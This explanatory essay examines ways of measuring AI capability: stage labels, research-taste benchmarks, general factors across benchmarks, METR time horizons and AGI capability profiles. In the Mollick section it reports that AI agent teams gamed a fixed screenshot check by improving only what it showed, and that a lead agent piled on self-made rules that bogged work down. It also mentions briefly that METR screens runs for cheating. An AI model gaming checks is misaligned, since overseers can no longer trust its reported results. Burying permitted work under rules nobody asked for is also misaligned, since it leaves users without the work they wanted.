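The result on designs makes the models look slightly better than they are. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards of evidence have risen since. A published paper also had to use data that existed, while a proposal can assume the data will be available. The result on questions is even less reliable, because the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is fixed at all. If not, neither a model nor a person can be shown to ask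 questions at an expert level.

Experts in AI safety research agree to some extent on which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals after letting researchers discuss their disagreements and keeping only judgments made with strong confidence. They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 fell clearly short of that, agreeing 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs, where chance would give 46. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable.

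In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with a whole research community. Models read the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Zhong and colleagues compared these with the papers that people published in 2026, counting how many elements of each paper, such as its problem or method, also appeared in at least one proposal. By this measure, the proposals' agreement with the human papers was 18% of the human papers' agreement with one another.

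When experts rated proposals and papers without knowing their origin, they rated the proposals with no human counterpart lowest. This was worth testing because a proposal nobody else had thought of could be brilliant. The models in IdeaTaste found the right topics more easily than workable methods, the reverse of what Hall and Myers found. The choice of models may explain the difference. At least four of the six in IdeaTaste were small, cheap ones, while the best designs in Hall and Myers's study came from the leading models of 2026. IdeaTaste is therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models can do.

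### Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2

Benchmarks test parts of research separately, while a user sees how well the parts work together. Mollick, the business professor who helped coin the phrase "jagged frontier", tried Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, before its release. His *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

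Mollick asked the model to turn a small keyboard into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions, and it wrote six working games at the first attempt. He also asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas and built a service for equipment salespeople using public agendas from 201 local governments. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He did not test whether the model could run the business, and doubted that it could do so alone.

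The weaknesses Mollick found differed from those of 2023. Fable 5.2 rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and Mollick found no major factual errors. But the first version was dull, and the second included a childish game with bells. Fable corrected each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

A larger project went wrong more slowly. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) describes how teams of Fable agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Some were poor, and three teams had independently made a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told the agents to stop building and polish what they had. They required each new version of a world to beat the old one in 12 fixed screenshots, and the teams soon learned to improve only what those screenshots showed. The lead agent banned this and kept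 adding rules as new problems appeared. Twelve days later the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and approving a single world took about a day.

Fable's research paper had the same fault. On first reading, Mollick thought it was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student. This comparison is more useful than most stage labels because Mollick teaches such students and was judging one piece of work. But the model had answered every criticism by adding another analysis, and the paper had grown to 182 pages. A second-year student might well do this once, but an advisor would tell them to cut it and expect the next paper to be shorter.

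This is one person's experience with tasks he picked himself, and he had no human team to compare with. He admits that his order to polish was vague, and many human organisations have produced similar rulebooks from vaguer orders. Still, his experience fits the other evidence. Both models did difficult work well, but Fable 5.1 didn't check whether a result was noise, and Fable 5.2 didn't check whether a paper was too long.

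In April 2025, Mollick had already used the phrase "Jagged AGI" for a system that was superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that people needed expertise to find out where it worked (quoted in Willison, 2025). By November 2026, Mollick was writing that the gaps no longer came from simple errors or made-up facts. That is probably right for the kind of work he gave AI.

### The forecast, field by field

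Aschenbrenner expected models to outperform PhDs and the best experts by the end of 2027. With about a year left, whether they do depends on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Evidence | Expert stage by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering science questions | Astra at 96% on GPQA Diamond, experts at 70% to 80% | Yes |
| Proving theorems | Riemann hypothesis, gaps between primes | Yes, at least with a mathematician's guidance |
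| Designing AI experiments | Opus 5.5 at 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency | Yes, on small tasks with a clear score |
| Designing studies in political science | Graders usually preferred the 2026 models' designs | Probably |
| Choosing what to study | Weaker questions, and 60% on TASTE against 77% for people | Not yet, as far as anyone can measure it |
| Running a long project alone | Mollick's rulebook and 182-page paper | No |

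The forecast looks very accurate in the upper rows. It was too cautious in mathematics, where models helped settle the field's most famous problem more than a year before the deadline. It may prove too cautious in physics as well. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Murati's narrower forecast, of PhD-level work on specific tasks, has fully come true.

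The lower rows matter more to the essay's argument, because its expert stage was supposed to include AI researchers who could take over a whole job, which involves choosing problems as well as solving them. TasteVal measures the part of that job on which models were most likely to do well, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their forecasts are too high if models improve more slowly at choosing problems. None of the evidence shows that models can't learn to choose well. Models' designs for political studies were poor until the end of 2025 but better than a leading scholar's a few months later.

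Some fields are missing from the table. Much doctoral work takes place in laboratories, in archives or in the field, and a language model can't pipette or interview anyone. In field biology, for example, "PhD-level" can describe at most the work done at a desk. Kahn reports that at Davos in January 2026, the AI researcher Yann LeCun complained that models could pass the bar exam but didn't really deal with the physical world.

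Low scores on difficult benchmarks don't by themselves show that a model falls short of the expert stage. OpenAI lists Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench (a test of professional work) and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro (a biology test). Without scores from human experts on the same tests, these percentages can't show whether Astra is above or below them.

### Labels above "PhD"

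Schools have no stage after the doctorate, so any higher label has to come from elsewhere. At Davos, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years, according to Kahn. But a Nobel Prize rewards one discovery, often decades later, once other scientists have seen what came of it. Nobody takes a test for it, and the winners have no typical score. There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the field where the label would now fit best.

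OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, preferred the term "AGI". At Astra's launch, he welcomed people to the AGI era and said they might look back on that model as the moment it began, 秦 (2026) reports in *AGI时代来了*. People define the term in many ways. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*, explains that OpenAI's mission statement defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Mollick's definition leaves out most actual jobs, and he still says only that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it. Hassabis requires everything a human mind can do, including the best work of the greatest scientists and artists. A model could meet Mollick's standard years before it met Hassabis's.

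Altman has gone further and said that AI is already beginning to pass AGI on the way to "superintelligence", which Kahn explains as AI smarter than all humans combined. There can be no human norm for superintelligence, because a norm needs people who typically get the score. The highest level with a human norm is the best attempt by a human expert, which is the standard in TasteVal. Above that level, researchers can only compare models with one another or measure the difference in units such as hours of computing.

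## One scale in place of age, from shared benchmark factors to task length

Stage labels place every model on a single scale from toddler to expert. The ages on the scale are mostly guesses, but the scale itself may be worth keeping. Murati, Aschenbrenner and Altman disagreed about what age to assign GPT-3 but agreed on the order of the models, and a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on others.

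A single number also makes it possible to measure the speed of progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Nobody could make such an estimate from a dozen separate scores that had all changed by different amounts.

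Researchers have tried two kinds of unit for measuring language models on a single scale that doesn't use human ages. One comes from correlations between benchmark scores, and the other from how long tasks take people.

### Extracting a general factor

Researchers look for a general factor among models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. The table shows the percentage scores of five invented models on two benchmarks, and the two factors calculated from those scores.

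| Model | Mathematics | Coding | General factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 62 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 40 | 56 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| C | 50 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 80 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| E | 70 | 74 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

The calculation first puts both benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting the benchmark's average from each score and dividing the result by the benchmark's standard deviation. Mathematics has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so E's 70 becomes +1.41. Coding has an average of 68 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so E's 74 becomes +0.71. Multiplying each model's two standardised scores gives 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their average, 0.8, is the correlation between the benchmarks.

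A method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the scores on which the models differ most. For two positively correlated benchmarks, the weights are always equal:

g = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

where z₁ and z₂ are the standardised scores. The variance of g is 1 plus the correlation, or 1.8. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, which makes 2 in total, so the general factor explains 1.8/2, or 90%, of the variation. The other 10% belongs to the second factor, (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which is high for models that are better at mathematics than at coding, compared with the rest of the group. Models D and E have the same general factor, and only the second factor shows that E is the mathematician.

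### How strong the factor is

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this method to real models. It uses scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, MATH, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first factor explained 90% of the variation in these models' scores on the five benchmarks, compared with the 40% to 60% that the general factor typically explains in people.

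Some of that 90% arises because models released later are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged two to twelve because both increase with age, but shoe size is no guide to vocabulary among ten-year-olds. Krakauer removed the effect of release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and using only each model's distance above or below the line. The first factor still explained 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks remained positively correlated. A model that was good for its time at programming was usually good for its time at science questions too. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, covering 591 models and 12 benchmarks, found a general factor that explained 66%.

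These percentages don't show that models are more uniform than people, because the share a first factor explains depends on how many tests there are and how similar they are. Psychologists use longer and more varied sets of tests. With five benchmarks, the first factor has to explain at least 20% of the variance even if the scores are uncorrelated. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, the first factor of the five-benchmark set sometimes explained over 40%.

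The second factor explained 7%. It separated the word problems and short programs from the competition mathematics and hard science questions. Krakauer describes this as a division between procedural tasks and reasoning tasks. But almost every random shuffle of the data produced a stronger second factor, so this one may be noise.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from every score and found that seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative. He interprets this as evidence of specialisation, with models gaining in one ability while losing in another. The subtraction itself probably explains much of the pattern. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the general factor, so after the subtraction each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, and a model that is high on one must be low on others. If the remaining scores vary by similar amounts,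 this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24. Some individual correlations were much further from zero, so the division between procedures and reasoning may still be real.

### Whether newer models are weakening it

The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to models released at about the same time. The first factor explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks for seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% for seven models from the following six months. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all relied on larger models and more data, which improved every score together, and then began to specialise in coding, long chains of reasoning or tool use. Training with rewards that a computer can check should have this effect, since it improves some abilities much more than others.

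Scores near the maximum could also weaken the factor. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. When most models answer nearly all of the arithmetic problems correctly, the remaining differences are small and partly random, which weakens their correlation with scores on other tests. The factor would shrink even if no developer specialised. Seven models in each period are too few to separate these explanations.

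On four of the benchmarks, the share fell further after September 2024, to 64%, but that figure comes from only four models, so unrelated scores could easily produce a share as high. Later results fit Krakauer's account. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed a Claude model on software. These results don't show that the general factor has disappeared, because both models are far ahead of GPT-4 in both mathematics and software.

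### Why a strong factor doesn't make a model like a person

Suppose all five models in the invented example had scored 50 points lower on coding. Their scores would be 12, 6, 18, 30 and 24, and all would be bad programmers. The correlation would still be 0.8, and the general factor would still explain 90% of the variation, because the calculation starts by subtracting the average. A general factor shows that models which are better than others at one thing tend to be better at another, but it can't show whether a model is about as good at both by human standards.

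The same is true of the general factor in people, but we are familiar with average people. If we hear that a ten-year-old has average ability, we can imagine what the child can do, because we have met other ten-year-olds. Nobody has a similar picture of an average language model. If all models were very good at science questions and very bad at counting mugs, and the better models were slightly better at both, they would have a very strong general factor but not resemble any person.

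None of the five benchmarks involves pictures, so the factor can't measure the abilities behind most of the errors in Humanity's First Exam. Even among tests of text, Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU. Different benchmarks would therefore give a different line.

Krakauer's scale also has no fixed unit. It runs from 0 for the weakest of the 19 models, Llama 2, to 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-3.5 scores 14, GPT-4 58 and GPT-4o 86. Adding a stronger model would lower every existing score above 0, even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

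### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon does have a fixed unit, an hour of human work. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It describes a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take skilled people.

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. A computer scores every attempt.

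| Task | Time for a person |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Work out a data format from examples and write a program to convert it | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years of experience to do most of the tasks, and timed them. They received the same instructions as the models. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes. The original study used over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

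The models then attempt the tasks, with tools for running commands and editing files. METR now runs each model six times on every task, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the length of task at which the model should succeed 50% of the time.

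A model's horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon for 50%, which corresponds to a β of 0.86. On that curve, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour task. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about 17 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more short tasks. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was wider in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, which were 14 and a half hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

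### From two seconds to a work week

The table lists each model's time horizon beside its stage label. The first three time horizons are from METR's original series, and the first three labels are Aschenbrenner's. The label for GPT-5 is Altman's.

| Model | Stage label | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary schooler | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high schooler | 5 minutes |
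| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | | about an hour |
| GPT-5 (2025) | PhD-level expert | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (late 2026) | | about a work week |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which uses METR's corrected estimate. The one for Astra comes from The Information, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

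GPT-3's horizon was between four and five times as long as GPT-2's, or about two doublings, and GPT-4's was 33 times as long as GPT-3's, or about five. Measured in doublings, the essay's step from elementary schooler to smart high schooler was more than twice as large as its step from preschooler to elementary schooler. If GPT-2 is four years old, GPT-3 eight and GPT-4 seventeen, each doubling corresponds to about 1.8 years in both steps. But as with orders of magnitude of compute, the rate is constant only because eight was the age chosen for GPT-3.

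The horizons also correspond poorly to how long a child of each age can work. A four-year-old can spend ten minutes on a tower of blocks, and a smart high schooler can spend a month on a science project, so neither resembles a system that can do five-minute tasks half the time. Yet few high schoolers could fix a molecular simulation at all. METR compares models with professionals, and extending the comparison to children would require timing them on the same tasks.

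Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models had mainly become more reliable, better at logic and using tools, and better at adapting when something went wrong. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended this trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. According to Faisal, the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026. At that rate, a horizon of one 40-hour working week would grow to a working month in about seven months.

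Forecasts on a scale like this can be checked, unlike a prediction that models will go from the second to the fourth year of a PhD. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Less than two months later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative.

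### What an hour measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that models usually finish much faster than people do. People often misread the horizon as the time a model can work alone. Repeating a task doesn't lengthen it. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems remain one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at once. This partly answers the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has questioned whether a task is harder because it takes longer. But even a single task can take a person a long time because it involves a lot of reading or typing, which a model does very quickly.

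The horizon depends on which people METR times, just as Binet and Simon's ages depended on which schools they visited. The professionals come to each task with no background, like new employees. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. A model with a one-hour horizon measured against the contractors' times would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes measured against the maintainers'.

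Like a year on an age-equivalent scale, a tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with length. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the range where difficulty hardly changes, so part of the rapid progress after it came from small gains in ability that lengthened the horizon a lot.

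The data has always been weakest for the longest tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed everything between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Models caught up within weeks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours on this set are unreliable.

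The trend in time horizons is much more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human times. METR uses only successful attempts to estimate those times, so a task that most people failed can look as easy as one that everyone finished in the same time. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend.

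### Different horizons for different work

METR's tasks are mainly text. Kwa and colleagues chose tasks that a model could do entirely by typing commands, partly because models were better with text than with images. According to a January note from METR (2026), the same method gave similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images. By that ratio, a model with a two-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of one to three minutes for clicking through an ordinary program. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

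METR expects that time horizons across all economically valuable work would vary by several orders of magnitude. Time isn't a good measure of difficulty in every field. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance programming job, which ought to rise with the hours it takes, was unrelated to whether a model could do it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks that take people moments, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, while AI quickly does others that would take people extremely long. Counting the mugs without steam in a picture takes a person a few seconds, which would put it near GPT-2's horizon, but models with horizons thousands of times longer still sometimes get it wrong.

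The success rate also varies among software tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% chance at two hours mostly means that the model can do some two-hour tasks but not others.

A bigger question is how well the horizon predicts performance in a real job. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. METR later found that success also dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

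*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the difference is enormous. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. According to Faisal's summary, the horizons at 80% success were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

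Much of this gap could come from differences between the people setting the times. If the companies count the minutes their own experienced employees would need, and METR's contractors are 5 to 18 times slower than such people, the 33-fold gap shrinks to between twofold and sevenfold. That would be a real shortfall, but the chart would still have some value. Naam also found that the gap has been growing. A difference between employees and contractors doesn't explain this, because it should stay about the same from month to month, so models have probably been improving faster on METR's kind of task than on the companies' own.

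### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models' abilities that matter for AI research, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers.

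For longer tasks, METR has mostly had to estimate the human times, as Faisal notes. Timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks would be slow and very expensive. A "work week" for Astra is therefore a less reliable measurement than the five minutes for GPT-4, even though both appear on the same chart.

Two of the new tasks required judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, but newer models did much better than their predecessors. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

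These results agree with the evidence on research taste, where models also did better at carrying out a study than at deciding what was worth studying. They are weaker evidence of how quickly the weakness will disappear, because METR has few such tasks and the only scale for them is its staff's opinion. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the new evaluations but thought much more work was needed. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks, and people disagree about what that gap means.

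Judgment is hard to fit on a time scale. An experienced researcher may see in a minute that a proposed evaluation is useless, while a beginner might not see it in a month. Either time would be a poor measure of how difficult the decision was.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, just after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a measure that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. He wanted a way for companies to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it equals 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal in bits. If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2, so the perplexity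 is 4, the same as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can calculate it without hiring experts or writing tasks. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models continued to improve.

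## A profile of abilities in place of a single stage

A time horizon or a perplexity is a single number, so it can't show that a model proves theorems but miscounts mugs. Some researchers have therefore published capability profiles instead. The idea comes from psychologists who test people, though Krakauer remarks that AI researchers had mostly argued about general intelligence without consulting the psychologists' work.

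### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

The best-known profile comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built over decades from correlations between people's test scores. Almost all major IQ tests are based on it. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list, at the bottom.

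Hendrycks and colleagues took ten areas from the theory and made each worth up to 10 points. A model's total, out of 100, is its AGI score.

| Area | What it includes | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, theory of mind | 0 | 7 |
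| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what was learned recently | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
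| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from mathematics and reasoning, and ten from seeing and hearing, which the version of GPT-4 in the table couldn't do. Both models scored zero for storing memories. Sample questions for that area include what the user talked about with someone yesterday and what the main conflict was in a film the user showed the model last weekend. Both models lost such information when a conversation ended.

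A zero in this table means that a model fell short of the standard, not that it had none of the ability. GPT-4 has no points for calculus, although it got a 4 out of 5 on the AP Calculus exam, and none for theory of mind, although it matched adults on false-belief stories. Hendrycks and colleagues invite people to grade models themselves, using task descriptions and some examples rather than a fixed benchmark, so two careful graders could easily give the same model different totals.

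Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which developers use a strength to cover for a weakness. A very long prompt can substitute for long-term memory, and a search tool can substitute for accurate recall. Aschenbrenner had welcomed much the same additions as "unhobbling", but Hendrycks and colleagues think they create an illusion of general ability. The distinction hardly matters to a user with a short task, but they argue that long prompts are expensive to run and stop working for jobs that require days or weeks of accumulated knowledge.

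### What to do about the zero

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. Adding up points doesn't fit this comparison, because ten points for mathematics make up for a complete lack of memory. They acknowledge that a model could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage and still suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'", so they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

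For GPT-5, the arithmetic mean (the usual average) and the geometric mean are

(9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3) / 10 = 5.7

(9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 0 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3)^(1/10) = 0

The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero. It is zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and so shows no progress between them. If GPT-5 had one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump to 4.9, while its arithmetic mean would rise only to 5.8. Two more points for memory storage would raise the geometric mean only to 5.4.

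Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise in a family of averages that includes both:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p determines how far high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, M(p) is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, M(p) approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. For example, scores of 9 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 5, a geometric mean of 3 and a harmonic mean of 1.8. If p keeps falling, M(p) approaches the lowest score. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, which corresponds to the area under a curve.

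| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati's 58% is one point above the published total. The 16% is GPT-5's geometric mean, which would be zero if Fourati did not replace each zero score with a floor of one millionth. The result depends heavily on that choice. With scores written as fractions of 1, the published row gives about 15% with a floor of one millionth, 31% with one thousandth and 8% with one billionth. The area measure is much less sensitive to the floor. With a true zero, it would be about 22% for GPT-5, close to the reported figure.

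Fourati argues that 24% is also more realistic than 58%, because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of ARC's visual puzzles. That agreement looks like a coincidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities have no common unit. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in a contest based on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, but this does not mean that the 2026 winner had 91% of a well-educated adult's abilities.

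The area measure also doesn't reflect how much each weakness matters. Being unable to remember yesterday rules out far more kinds of work than deafness does. But someone with amnesia and full marks in the other nine areas would get 90% by the arithmetic mean and about 36% by the area measure, and a deaf person with full marks in everything that doesn't involve sound would get the same scores, if the few sound questions in other areas are left out.

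Splitting abilities more finely creates a similar difficulty. GPT-5's 6 points for auditory processing come from full marks for recognising speech and partial marks for its voice. It scored nothing for phonetics, rhythm or music. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of these parts would be close to zero. The same method would give a person with no sense of rhythm a score near zero for auditory processing, even if they could hear well.

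Fourati also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%. The penalty for unevenness makes less sense there because the benchmarks differ so much in difficulty. GPT-5.1 scored 88% on GPQA Diamond and 1% on a set of very hard math contest problems. A low score should count as a weakness only if people would do better, and most well-educated adults would probably get none of those problems right.

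### High-school graduates as a comparison group

Google DeepMind's framework centres on comparing AI systems with people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that earlier attempts, including the ten-area definition, lack robust comparisons with human performance. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

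The system does many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that it can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check the tasks and results. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people and hard for AI. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the system's score is the percentage of those adults it outperforms. Thurstone recommended something similar in 1926 for people too old for mental age to apply.

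The adults should be representative of people who have finished upper secondary school, which in the United States means a high-school diploma. The diploma is a minimum requirement, so the sample will also include nurses, engineers and people with doctorates. A system at the 50th percentile in reasoning has outscored half of this group on specified tasks. By contrast, when Aschenbrenner called GPT-4 a smart high schooler in his essay, he compared it with a remembered or imagined teenager and extended the comparison to abilities that nobody had tested.

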